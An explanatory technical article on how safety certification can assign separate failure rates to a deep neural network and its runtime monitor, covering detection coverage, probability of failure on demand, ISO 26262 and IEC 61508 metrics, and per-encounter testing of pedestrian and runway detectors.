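# Separate failure rates for deep learning components and their supervisor monitors in safety certification

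## What are the two parts, and how can each one fail?

A safety-critical system is one whose malfunction can injure or kill people, such as a car's automatic brake, an aircraft's landing aid or a train's obstacle detector. Engineers increasingly build these systems around a deep neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights adjusted by training on example data. Because nobody can guarantee that a trained network will always give the right answer, designers often pair it with a monitor, which checks the network during operation and triggers a safe action when it detects signs of an error. The network fails when it gives a wrong answer, and the monitor fails when it lets a wrong answer through or raises an alarm over a right one. Safety certification, in which an authority decides whether a system may enter service, requires evidence about both components.

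Engineers also call the monitor a "supervisor" or "runtime monitor". In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) found that earlier work called it a safety kernel, checker, guardian agent, safety bag or emergency layer.

### From sensor to fallback

In a car that must brake for pedestrians, a camera sends an image to the network, which outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score. The monitor uses some mix of the image, the network's output, the network's internal values and readings from other sensors to decide whether to accept or flag the output. If the monitor accepts it, the braking controller uses the boxes. Otherwise, the system takes the fallback, a prearranged safe action such as stopping or handing over to a simpler system.

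*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a fuller version for road vehicles. Several different networks process data from lidar (laser ranging), radar and cameras, and one monitor excludes any network whose output differs too much from the others. Another monitor looks for objects unlike those in the training data. When it finds one, the system switches perception to a fixed procedure that involves no learning, much like the "safe track" proposed in *Towards Structured Evaluation of Deep Neural Network Supervisors* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2019). The procedure groups lidar points into clusters and fits rectangles to vehicles and cylinders to pedestrians. If the problem is serious enough, the car performs a minimal-risk manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop.

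A monitor's flag is useful only if the fallback works and there is still time to use it. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics and related systems, makes this point about detection in general and adds that a single sensing or timing fault can cause both the monitor and the fallback to fail. The fallback therefore has its own failure rate, which is not included in the network's or the monitor's.

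### Why the network needs a monitor

With ordinary safety software, an engineer writes down what the program must do, a programmer writes the code, and a reviewer compares the two line by line. This still works for some tasks. Ferreira and colleagues give the example of an industrial robot that must not hit anyone. The rule "stop if the braking distance exceeds the distance to the nearest obstacle" is complete, and a laser can measure the distance to the obstacle. But a car that has to stop for pedestrians and only slow down for other vehicles must tell the two apart, and a simple laser reading is not enough for that.

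No one has managed to write the corresponding rule for camera images. Aslam and colleagues point out that a pedestrian detector must cope with human postures and lighting conditions that engineers cannot specify at the level of pixels. Engineers therefore train a network on examples, which leaves the reviewer without a full specification to check it against. The reviewer also cannot do the source code review that the automotive safety standard ISO 26262 calls for, because, as Henriksson and colleagues note, a modern network may consist of hundreds of millions of weights that nobody can explain individually. Ferreira and colleagues add that the space of possible images is too large to test exhaustively and that networks often give wrong answers with high confidence. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) had already concluded that an assessor must assume a learned component will fail from time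 to time.

A monitor for conventional software can, in principle, be perfect. Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, call a checker "complete" if its specification requires it to catch every wrong output and pass every right one. For example, a checker can verify a computed square root by squaring it and comparing the result with the original number. But confirming that an image contains no pedestrians is the same problem the network was supposed to solve, so the monitor has to rely on indirect signs, such as poor contrast or a bounding box that suddenly appears in front of the car. These signs can lead the monitor to miss wrong outputs or reject right ones, so its failure rates need to be measured too.

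### Safety cases and certification

The developer's main document in certification is often a safety case. BSI's *safety case* (2023), an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, defines the term as a structured argument, with supporting evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular application in a particular operating environment. For a network with a monitor, the argument might include two claims that each need their own tests: that the network fails on at most one pedestrian encounter in a hundred, and that the monitor catches at least nine in ten of those failures.

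Regulators have applied the approach to driverless cars. On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, and according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), it centres on a safety case. The law firm summary *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* describes the evidence as a combination of simulation, controlled testing and real-world data, because regulators accept no single method as sufficient.

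The "particular operating environment" in BSI's definition corresponds to what engineers call the operational design domain, the stated conditions (such as place, weather and speed) in which the system is meant to work. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) specifies one for a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The runway must have distinctive markings and be fully visible, the aircraft must be inside a defined approach cone for that runway and no other, and the landing must take place in clear daylight. The operational profile, by contrast, describes how often each kind of situation comes up in real use. Two airlines could fly within the same domain with very different profiles.

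### The four outcomes of a demand

Reliability engineers count failures per demand, where a demand is one occasion when the system must respond correctly. For the car, each encounter with a pedestrian is one demand, and it may last dozens of camera frames.

Counting errors by frame can give a very different picture from counting accidents. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) ran 53 simulations in which a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars while various faults degraded the camera image. The monitor did well when scored by frame, catching about three quarters of the network's errors. Without the monitor, collisions occurred in 15% of the scenarios. The monitor prevented only half of them, and it cut the car's availability by 80%. The two scores differ partly because an emergency stop was final, so a false alarm in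 a single frame kept the car stationary for the rest of the run.

On any demand the network is either right or wrong, and the monitor either accepts or flags its output. Suppose a developer tests the car on 100,000 demands (the numbers are invented, and chosen for easy arithmetic):

| | Monitor accepts | Monitor flags | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network correct | 97,020 | 1,980 | 99,000 |
| Network wrong | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
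| Total | 97,120 | 2,880 | 100,000 |

In the 97,020 demands where the network is correct and the monitor accepts its output, the car drives on as it should. The 1,980 correct but flagged outputs are false alarms, which reduce availability and sometimes safety. In a drone emergency-landing task, Guerin and colleagues found that rejecting a good landing site could be dangerous because there might not be another. In 900 demands the network is wrong and the monitor flags the output, so the fallback can take over. The remaining 100 are dangerous because the network is wrong and the monitor accepts its output, so the car acts on it.

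All the rates come from this table.

| Rate | How to calculate it | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Network failure rate | wrong outputs ÷ all demands | 1,000 ÷ 100,000 = 1% |
| Detection coverage | flagged wrong outputs ÷ all wrong outputs | 900 ÷ 1,000 = 90% |
| Missed-failure rate | accepted wrong outputs ÷ all wrong outputs | 100 ÷ 1,000 = 10% |
| False-alarm rate | flagged correct outputs ÷ all correct outputs | 1,980 ÷ 99,000 = 2% |
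| Residual failure rate | accepted wrong outputs ÷ all demands | 100 ÷ 100,000 = 0.1% |
| Acceptance rate | accepted outputs ÷ all demands | 97,120 ÷ 100,000 = 97.12% |

"Wrong" here means wrong in a way that matters for safety, so a box that is two pixels too wide would not normally count. Engineers may also state the network failure rate per hour. For example, if a car meets ten pedestrians an hour and its network fails on 1% of them, the network fails once every ten hours on average.

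The denominators are easy to mix up. The same 100 missed failures are 10% of the network's failures but 0.1% of all demands, so a developer who quotes the wrong figure is off by a factor of a hundred. Even with a false-alarm rate of 2%, more than two thirds of the monitor's 2,880 flags are false, because the network is right 99 times as often as it is wrong.

Detection coverage depends on both the monitor and the component it checks. Popov and Strigini stress that one cannot define it without specifying that component. Suppose a network has 1,000 failures and the monitor catches 900 of them. If the developer retrains the network and removes 500 of the failures that the monitor caught, detection coverage drops from 90% to 80%, although the monitor is unchanged and the same 100 dangerous demands remain.

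Real monitors can be far from the invented 90%. Dario and colleagues tested their runway network on 2,212 synthetic images and counted an answer as correct only if the network's box closely matched the true runway. The network was wrong on 20.2% of the images. With three monitors running together, 9.7% of all answers were wrong and flagged ("safety gain"), 10.5% were wrong and accepted ("residual hazard"), and 31.1% were correct but flagged ("availability cost"). Dario and colleagues take these names from Guerin and colleagues. Converted from shares of all images into the rates above, the results give a detection coverage of 48%, a false-alarm rate of 39% and an acceptance rate of 59%. These rates are for single images, not whole landings, and Dario and colleagues judge the availability too low for deployment.

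### Two opposite meanings of "coverage"

Popov and Strigini use "coverage" for the chance that the checker flags a failure when one occurs. In machine learning, the word often means nearly the reverse. In selective prediction, which studies models that may decline to answer, coverage is the share of inputs that the model answers. *ShiftGuard* (2026) and *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) both define it that way, and Henriksson and colleagues plot it that way for network supervisors. In the example, coverage is 90% in the first sense and 97.12% in the second.

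The two figures happen to be close here, which makes it easier to miss when someone confuses the two meanings of "coverage". A monitor that is switched off accepts every output, so its coverage is 100% to a selective-prediction researcher, who counts accepted outputs, and 0% to a safety engineer, who counts detected failures. For a monitor that flags every output, the two figures are reversed. The terms "acceptance rate" and "detection coverage" avoid the ambiguity.

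Selective prediction also uses a measure called selective risk, which in the simplest case is the error rate among accepted outputs. In the example it is 100 ÷ 97,120, or 0.103%, almost the same as the residual failure rate. The two rates differ more when the monitor rejects many outputs. For the runway system, the residual failure rate is 10.5% of images, but the error rate among accepted images is close to 18%.

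### What "independent" can mean

Developers usually describe the monitor as independent of the network, which can mean several things. The monitor may use different sensors, fixed rules instead of learning or some other different method, or different training data. A different team may have built it. A monitor can be independent in one of these respects and not in the others.

One of the runway monitors uses different sensors and a different method from the network. It compares the aircraft's position and attitude, which satellite and inertial instruments could supply in service, with the limits of the approach cone. Because it doesn't use the camera, a dirty lens cannot corrupt its result, but it cannot detect the dirt either. A second monitor measures brightness, saturation and two other simple properties of the image, and flags values that were rare in training. It is meant to catch out-of-distribution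 inputs, which are unlike the network's training data, whether or not the network gets them wrong. Its method differs from the network's, but it works on the same camera image and takes its limits from the same training set. In the road-vehicle design of Aslam and colleagues, the fallback procedure involves no learning, but it uses lidar, which the networks it replaces may also use.

Separate training data matter because datasets contain mistakes. If the people labelling the network's training data routinely overlooked wheelchair users, a monitor trained on the same labels would probably miss them too. Ferreira and colleagues see an advantage in having a separate team of safety specialists develop the monitor, since this brings in different expertise. They also see a drawback to independence, because a monitor with no access to the network has little information about where that network is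 weak.

Some monitors therefore read the network's own internal values, and these are independent only in a weak sense. The third runway monitor, for example, records the values that the network's last layer produces for correct detections, and flags later detections whose values fall outside the recorded ranges. On ordinary test images, it caught about as many errors as each of the other two monitors, with less than half the false alarms.

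Then Dario and colleagues added heavy noise to the images. The network got 81.6% of them wrong, and the third monitor flagged only about 6% of those errors while flagging 46% of the correct answers. Dario and colleagues attributed this monitor's weakness on corrupted images to its close tie to the network, which exposes it to the same disturbances. It likely also struggles because it checks values attached to each box the network draws, so it has nothing to check when the network misses the runway entirely. The image-statistics monitor caught every error at that noise level, but only because it rejected every image.

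Guerin and colleagues found something similar with a small image classifier under altered lighting. A monitor that used the classifier's own internal features flagged about 23% of its wrong answers and about 23% of its right ones, which is no better than flagging at random. A monitor with separately trained features caught 57% of the wrong answers but also flagged 45% of the right ones. Whether the failure rates of the network and the monitor can be multiplied also depends on how strongly the two tend to fail on the same demands.

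## Which traditional reliability metrics still apply to a neural network?

Engineers developed most reliability metrics for hardware, and a metric applies to a neural network only if it does not depend on parts breaking or wearing out. Probability of failure on demand still applies, provided the developer states which demands the system will face. So does diagnostic coverage, the hardware term for detection coverage. Mean time between failures, proof-test intervals and the ISO 26262 hardware metrics describe the chip that runs the network, but not what the network has learned. The IEC 61508 integrity levels and aviation's one-in-a-billion figure are targets for a whole function or aircraft, so a network can only receive a share of them.

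### Random and systematic failure

A random failure happens at an unpredictable moment to a part that was working, such as when a solder joint cracks or a particle of radiation flips a bit in memory. Records of thousands of similar parts still give a fairly stable average failure rate. A systematic failure comes from a design mistake and appears whenever the triggering conditions occur. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) gives the example of two program threads that wrongly access the same variable at the same time. It cites ISO 26262's rule that only a change to the design, the documentation or something similar can remove the cause of a systematic failure.

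A trained network's errors are systematic. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a network that has stopped learning is a fixed function, so the same image always produces the same answer. If it misses a cyclist in one image today, it will miss her in that image next year. All the randomness comes from the input, because nobody knows which images the camera will deliver.

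Adding a second copy of the same network doesn't improve reliability if both copies look at the same image, because every failure affects both. Redundant hardware can do better because only some failures are shared. *SIL Calculations* (2024), The 61508 Association's training material on the general standard for electronic safety systems, gives an example with a pair of shut-off valves, assuming that 10% of valve failures affect both at once. The pair fails on about 0.1% of demands, while one valve alone would fail on nearly 1% by the same formulas.

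### Constant failure rate and mean time between failures

Hardware failure rates typically follow a "bathtub curve", which *Modeling the Interdependent Coupling of Safety and Security* (2025) divides into three periods. The rate starts high while defective parts fail, stays low and roughly constant for most of the product's life, and rises again as parts wear out. If the rate in the middle period is a constant λ failures per hour, a part survives t hours with probability e^(−λt), and the mean time between failures is 1/λ. For example, a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour means one failure every two million hours on average.

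Neither figure describes a network, because its weights do not wear out. One can still calculate an hourly failure rate, but it depends on the traffic as much as on the network. In the earlier example, the network fails once every ten hours when the car meets ten pedestrians an hour. In a district with thirty pedestrians an hour, the same network would fail about once every three hours and twenty minutes.

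A neural network can still undergo something like ageing when its environment changes. If electric scooters appear on the roads or a city replaces its street lighting, the network starts to receive images it handles badly. Pai notes that the network's failure probability stays constant only while the mix of inputs is stable. A bathtub curve cannot predict when that mix will change, because it describes only the component and not its environment.

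### Probability of failure on demand

Probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the chance that a safety system fails when it is needed. For hardware, engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. For example, a pressure sensor might develop dangerous, unnoticed faults at a rate of λ per hour, and a technician might check for them every T hours in a "proof test". A fault is equally likely to start at any point between two tests, so on average it goes unnoticed for half the interval, and the average PFD is roughly λ × T/2. If the sensor is tested once a year and has the 61508 Association's failure rate for a pressure transmitter, 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, its average PFD is 5 × 10⁻⁷ × 4,380, or about 0.2%, and testing it every six months would halve that.

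The proof-test calculation does not work for a neural network because a proof test finds parts that have broken since the last test, and a network's blind spots exist from its first day in service. Running the same test images again only gives the same results. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on certifying airliner systems, measures "exposure time" from when an item is known to be working properly until it is next known to be. A blind spot that nobody has found has no such starting point.

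The definition of PFD survives, however. Pai and Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, both write a network's failure probability as the same sum:

PFD = Σ p(x) × e(x)

Here x runs over all possible inputs, p(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use, and e(x) is 1 if the network gets x wrong and 0 otherwise. When a demand lasts many frames, x is the whole sequence. Training fixes every e(x), so the only probabilities in the formula are the p(x), which make up the operational profile. Bensalem and colleagues equate this sum with the PFD of IEC 61508.

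A PFD therefore means very little without a profile. Suppose (with invented numbers) that a network misses 0.5% of pedestrians by day and 5.5% at night. In a car that has 90% of its pedestrian encounters by day, the network's PFD is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 5.5%, or 1%. In a delivery van that has half its encounters at night, the PFD is 3%.

### Diagnostic coverage

Diagnostic coverage is the share of a component's faults that a safety mechanism detects and handles. *Quantified Fault Tree Techniques for Calculating Hardware Fault Metrics* (In Compliance, 2016) works through an example from electric power steering. A circuit that drives the steering motor can fail by sending it too much current, at an estimated rate of 28 FIT ("failures in time", or failures per billion hours). The safety mechanism compares the measured current with the commanded current and cuts the power if they don't match. With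 90% coverage, the residual rate is 28 × (1 − 0.9), or 2.8 FIT.

The same ratio makes sense for a network and its monitor, where it becomes detection coverage, but engineers have to obtain the value differently. The 90% comes from a table in ISO 26262, which can offer typical values because electronic parts fail in a limited number of familiar ways, such as a short circuit or a stuck signal. Each network has its own errors, so no comparable table could exist for pedestrian detectors, and a developer has to measure the coverage for each pairing of network and monitor.

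The 90% in the steering example covers only what the check can catch when its own hardware works. A broken current sensor or relay could disable the check, but the analyst deliberately leaves those faults out of the 90% and counts them separately. Similarly, the coverage measured by testing a monitor on a working computer doesn't include the chance that the monitor's own hardware has failed.

### The ISO 26262 hardware metrics

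ISO 26262 rates the risk of a car function from ASIL A, the lowest, to ASIL D, the highest. (ASIL stands for Automotive Safety Integrity Level.) It then uses three metrics to judge the hardware:

- The single-point fault metric measures how well the design prevents or detects faults that would be dangerous on their own. It equals 1 minus the rate of such faults that remain uncovered, divided by the total fault rate of the safety-related hardware.
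- The latent fault metric does the same for faults that go unnoticed and become dangerous only in combination with another fault. It equals 1 minus the rate of unnoticed faults, divided by the total fault rate after removing the uncovered single-point faults.
- The probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF) is the expected rate of dangerous hardware failures per hour. In the usual approximation, it equals the probability of such a failure over the product's life, divided by the length of that life.

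| Target | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-point fault metric | at least 90% | at least 97% | at least 99% |
| Latent fault metric | at least 60% | at least 80% | at least 90% |
| PMHF | below 100 FIT (recommended) | below 100 FIT | below 10 FIT |

In Compliance lists the PMHF targets, and *Hardware Development per ISO 26262 Part 5*, a set of online notes, gives those for latent faults.

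All three metrics are calculated from the failure rates of physical parts. A learned weight has no failure rate, so the metrics can't be calculated for the network itself. They still apply to the chip it runs on, which can fail at random. If radiation flips a bit in a stored weight, for example, the network may start giving wrong answers for images it handled correctly a minute earlier. Texas Instruments supplies tools that calculate the three metrics for its chips. A carmaker can then divide the allowed failure rate among components. In an example in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018), the control unit uses 3 of the 10 FIT that ASIL D allows, which leaves 7 FIT for everything else.

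The monitor's hardware needs the same analysis. According to the slides *ISO 26262 Fault Analysis in Safety Mechanisms*, a fault in the active part of a safety mechanism may cause danger directly, while a fault in the passive part does so only together with another fault. A monitor that can apply the brakes could therefore cause a rear-end collision by braking unnecessarily. If its alarm circuit fails silently, the failure does no harm until the network makes a mistake.

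*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* warns that the computers in automated vehicles are so much more powerful than older control units that many of these analyses become very burdensome or even impossible. Even a perfect result would cover only a small part of the problem. At 10 FIT, the hardware fails dangerously once in 100 million hours, while the network in the example fails once in ten hours, ten million times as often. An ASIL D rating for the chip is therefore not evidence that the pedestrian detector is reliable.

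### The IEC 61508 integrity levels

IEC 61508 is a general standard that many industries use or adapt. It defines four safety integrity levels (SILs), and each has two versions of its failure target. The 61508 Association lists the ranges per demand, and PR electronics, an instrument maker, lists both versions:

| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand: dangerous failures per hour |
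|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

*SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) explains that "low demand" means no more than one demand a year. An emergency valve in a chemical plant fits that description, but a car that meets ten pedestrians an hour does not. In the earlier example, the network and monitor together let through 0.1% of encounters as undetected failures. That rate would look like SIL 2 in the low-demand column, but at ten encounters an hour it produces 0.01 failures per hour, a thousand times the limit for even SIL 1.

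The usual conversion between the columns can also give the wrong rate for a network. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* converts a target of 2.1 × 10⁻³ per demand into 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour by doubling it and dividing by the 8,760 hours in a year. This works for parts that fail over time and stay failed until someone finds the fault. The same conversion would turn the car's 0.1% per demand into about 2.3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, more than 40,000 times lower than the real figure. The correct conversion for a network multiplies the failure probability per demand by the number of demands per hour.

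The targets also apply to the complete safety function, including sensors and brakes. *On the Properness of Incorporating Binary Classification Machine Learning Algorithms* (Gharib, Zoppi and Bondavalli, 2022) notes that most standards set no target for an individual component such as a classifier, so the developer has to work out the component's share from the design of the system. For a classifier that looks for hacking attempts inside a car, the paper arrives at an acceptable failure probability of about 1%. A developer can thus derive a network's allowance from a SIL target, but a test score alone does not justify calling it "a SIL 2 network".

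### One catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours

In aviation, the worse a failure's effects would be, the lower its allowed probability. The FAA's upper limits on average probability per flight hour are about 10⁻³ for minor effects, 10⁻⁵ for major effects, 10⁻⁷ for hazardous effects and 10⁻⁹ for catastrophic effects, which usually mean the loss of the aircraft.

The last figure dates from the certification of Concorde. According to the FAA, British regulators in the 1960s estimated that severe accidents happened about once per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They wanted the new aircraft's systems to do no worse, so they set a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system-related catastrophes together. Checking that total for every hazard was impractical, so they guessed that the systems could cause a catastrophe in at most a hundred ways and set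 a limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

The FAA's numerical limit on the probability of catastrophic failure still applies to an aircraft that contains a neural network, because a crash is just as severe whether a valve or a network caused it. But the FAA intends the limit only for "statistically controllable" hazards, and the aircraft must also meet a separate rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. If designers treat a wrong answer from the network as such a failure, a low network failure rate is not enough, and they must add another safeguard, such as a monitor or a second way of doing the job.

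### Why software gets an assurance level instead of a failure rate

Conventional software also fails systematically, and certification authorities decided not to put a failure rate on it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), the forerunner of the current guidance, said it was "not feasible to assess the number or kinds of software errors" that might remain after testing. Developers instead follow prescribed steps, such as writing requirements, reviewing code and testing, which become stricter as the possible consequences of failure get worse. Aviation calls the degree of strictness a development assurance level, and the ASIL plays a similar role for car software. According to *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, for example, the standard strongly recommends graceful degradation (continuing with reduced service after an error) at ASIL C, and adds independent parallel redundancy at ASIL D.

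Assurance levels describe how strict a process the software has passed, though people easily mistake them for failure rates. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists several industries' levels beside hourly failure rates, with aviation's level A at 10⁻⁹ and ASIL D at 10⁻⁸, but no one has measured such a rate for software. Pai explains that the assurance level and the numerical target are connected only because both depend on how severe a failure would be. Passing the strictest process, level A, does not show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours.

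Some of the prescribed steps give little information about a network. Code review fails because nobody can interpret the weights one by one. Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have run. In ordinary software it exposes gaps, such as a branch for a broken sensor that no test has reached. But a typical image network performs the same multiplications and additions on every image, so a single photo of an empty road can run nearly all of its code. Henriksson and colleagues describe attempts to replace this measure with "neuron coverage", the share of a network's units that the test images activate. Bensalem and colleagues doubt that neuron coverage helps. A single unit has no clear meaning in the way a program variable does, so high coverage may be unrelated to the property under test.

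The traditional steps remain useful for the ordinary code around the network. That code resizes the images, loads the weights and sets how many detections trigger the brakes. A bug there can ruin the output of a good network, and reviewers can find it with the usual methods.

### Should a network have a failure rate at all?

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does little to uncover the design problems behind systematic failures. An average failure rate can hide such problems. If wheelchair users account for 0.2% of a car's encounters and the network misses every one of them, the overall failure rate rises by only 0.2 percentage points. *In Compliance* adds that analysts who build a probability model may overlook systematic failures and tend to believe events are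 independent because they drew them separately in the diagram.

The argument for giving a neural network a failure rate is that it will sometimes fail, so the designer of the whole system needs to know how often. Bensalem and colleagues note that developers of conventional safety software can appeal to "possible perfection", the idea that a carefully built program may contain no dangerous faults. Nobody can plausibly claim this for a network, because its failures are too easy to find.

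Pai shows how a designer might use the answer in a system that warns pilots when they taxi towards a "No Entry" sign. A safety assessment limits the sign detector to 2 × 10⁻⁴ missed signs per taxi operation. The detector looks at twelve images and confirms a sign if it finds one in at least six of them. If errors were independent between images, a miss rate of up to about 12.4% per image would meet the limit, and Pai sets the requirement at 10%. Fault trees, which are diagrams of how component failures combine to cause a system failure, normally leave out software errors, but Pai includes the network's poor performance as an entry separate from random hardware failures.

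Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, because they show the same sign moments apart. Pai therefore uses the calculation only to set the requirement, and says developers must check it with realistic image sequences. If the network detected each sign either in all twelve images or in none, a 10% miss rate per image would mean missing 10% of signs, 500 times the budget.

*Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers* (Günther and Liggesmeyer, 2023) calculates a cautious upper estimate of the probability of failure on demand (PFD) from test results. In a simulation, a simple classifier (not a neural network) got 3% of 200 test points from one class wrong, and the method gave an upper estimate of 7.3%. The method assumes that the classifier's scores follow a bell curve. In a test on breast cancer data, this was true of the malignant cases but not the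 benign ones. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) also uses probabilities and rates for perception failures, and asks developers to state how uncertain each estimate is because they rarely have enough data.

On balance, the case for using a failure rate is stronger, as long as it does not replace the development steps. A network's failure rate can be estimated by recording how often it gives wrong answers on representative demands. This does not require counting the errors left in a program, which the FAA said in 1988 nobody can do. A rate of 1% is easy to observe, and even Pai's 2 × 10⁻⁴ may be feasible to measure, but demonstrating 10⁻⁹ directly would take an impractical amount of testing. The wheelchair example is a reason to report separate rates for important groups and conditions as well as the average.

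### Why attacks fall outside failure rates

A developer can estimate how often rain, glare and dirt on the lens occur. An attacker who sticks a patterned patch on a road sign to fool a car chooses the pattern because the network gets it wrong. In the PFD formula, the attacker replaces the normal p(x) with a distribution concentrated on inputs where e(x) is 1. A network that fails on one ordinary demand in a million can then fail every time, if the attacker can find and produce a suitable input. Counting past attacks does not give a dependable frequency either, because attackers repeat what works and change their methods when it stops working.

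Safety analyses often exclude attacks for this reason or leave them to security specialists. The FAA's definition of an "external event" covers bird strikes and lightning but not sabotage. Pai assumes that nobody has tampered with the images in this way but wants the failure probability to include abnormal inputs that occur naturally.

For attacks, a developer needs a worst-case claim, for example that the network will still recognise a stop sign with any patch covering less than 5% of it. One counterexample disproves the claim, however rare it would be in normal traffic. Formal verification can sometimes prove such a claim, but Bensalem and colleagues report that available methods can handle only limited numbers of neurons or limited changes to the input.

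A worst-case claim also needs a description of what the attacker can do, in place of the operational profile. For their hacking detector, Gharib and colleagues assume an attacker who can break in through one of the car's external connections and send harmful messages, but cannot tamper with the detector's training data. Their target of about 1% is harder to interpret with such an attacker. A detector might miss only 1% of the attacks in a test set, but an attacker who discovers one of the missed messages can send it to every car that uses that detector.

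## How is the failure rate of the network measured?

A developer measures a network's failure rate by running the network on a random sample of the demands it will meet in use and counting how many it gets wrong. The developer first has to define a failure and a demand, collect demands in realistic proportions, and establish the right answer for each one. Once the failures are counted, the developer calculates how far the true rate could be above the observed one. This method works well for rates around one failure in a thousand demands, but demonstrating a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take hundreds of thousands of years.

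### Which errors count as failures

A pedestrian detector makes many errors that could not hurt anyone, such as missing a man on the pavement 200 metres away. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) is a safety case for an experimental emergency braking system that runs in a simulator. It excludes these harmless errors from the network's failure rate. Radar tracks the objects ahead, and a network uses the camera image to decide whether each one is a pedestrian. A miss counts only if the pedestrian is on or close to the road and the radar predicts a collision in less than four seconds. Within 50 metres, the network may miss at most 7% of such pedestrians.

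The SMIRK developers also limit the opposite error, "ghost braking", because an unexpected emergency stop can be fatal and the driver cannot counteract it. On a slow freight train, stopping is usually the safe choice. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, therefore treat a false report of a clear track as the only hazardous error.

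When a network outputs a number instead of a label, the developer has to decide how large an error is dangerous. In *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a thesis written with Leonardo Helicopters, Dalla Corte (2026) proposes measuring the "exceedance rate", the share of test outputs whose error exceeds a safety threshold. An average error would be less useful because it can be small even when some errors are dangerous. If 99 predictions are off by one metre and the hundredth is off by 100 metres, the average error is only about two metres.

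Whether a test finds any failures can depend on how failure is defined. *Transferable Neural CBFs via Generalized Closure* (2026) reports tests of a learned function that steers drones away from obstacles. In one set of 288 runs, a four-rotor drone never hit anything, but in seven runs it entered the safety margin around an obstacle. The observed failure rate is 0% if only collisions count and 2.4% if entering the margin counts too. A developer should define failure before seeing the results, because it is easy to find reasons afterwards why a particular failure was harmless.

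### Frames or encounters

A camera that records 30 frames a second delivers 108,000 frames an hour. If the network gets one frame in 10,000 wrong, it makes about 11 errors an hour. Few of these errors would cause an accident, because losing sight of a pedestrian for a thirtieth of a second rarely matters.

Treating frames as independent gives an absurdly low estimate of how often the network misses enough frames in a row to cause harm. Suppose that harm takes ten consecutive misses, which last a third of a second, and that the network misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames. If the frames were independent, the probability of ten misses in a row would be 0.01¹⁰, or 1 in 10²⁰. At 108,000 frames an hour, that would happen about once in 100 billion years.

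The calculation goes wrong because neighbouring frames, like Pai's twelve images of one sign, are not independent. If the network misses a woman in a dark coat against a dark hedge, it will probably miss her again in the next frame. Suppose the chance of a miss rises from 1% to 90% after a miss in the previous frame. The probability of missing a given frame and the next nine is then 0.01 × 0.9⁹, or about 0.4%. Assuming independence made the answer too small by a factor of more than 10¹⁷.

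The 90% is invented, and a real figure would vary with the weather, the pedestrian's clothing and the street. A developer can avoid estimating it by counting whole encounters. They decide when an encounter begins and ends and which outcome is a failure, for example that the network does not report the pedestrian while the car can still stop. Each encounter then gives one result, which already includes any tendency of its frames to fail together.

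Suppose a test has 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, each 50 frames long, and the network misses the pedestrian in 500 of the 50,000 frames. The miss rate per frame is 1% however those misses are distributed. If they fall in 500 different encounters, one frame in each, the car brakes in time in every encounter and the network failure rate is 0%. If they make up ten complete encounters, the car fails to brake for ten pedestrians and the network failure rate is 1%.

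*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* partly accounts for encounters by measuring misses over sequences of five consecutive frames. In 99% of these sequences, the network must not miss any pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one frame. A network that missed each pedestrian in exactly one of every five frames would pass with a miss rate of 20%, while one that missed 2% of pedestrians in all five frames would fail with a miss rate of 2%. But at SMIRK's ten frames a second, five frames cover only half a second, so a two-second miss would count as four failed sequences even though it is one dangerous encounter.

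Counting encounters instead of pictures reduces the developer's results from 50,000 to 1,000, but 50 nearly identical pictures of one pedestrian are not 50 independent pieces of evidence.

### Collecting and labelling the demands

A test estimates the probability of failure on demand only if the developer draws its demands at random from the operational profile. Images left over from training are usually a poor choice, because developers often collect difficult cases on purpose or film in a handful of cities. Picking random times and places from the driving records of many cars would be better.

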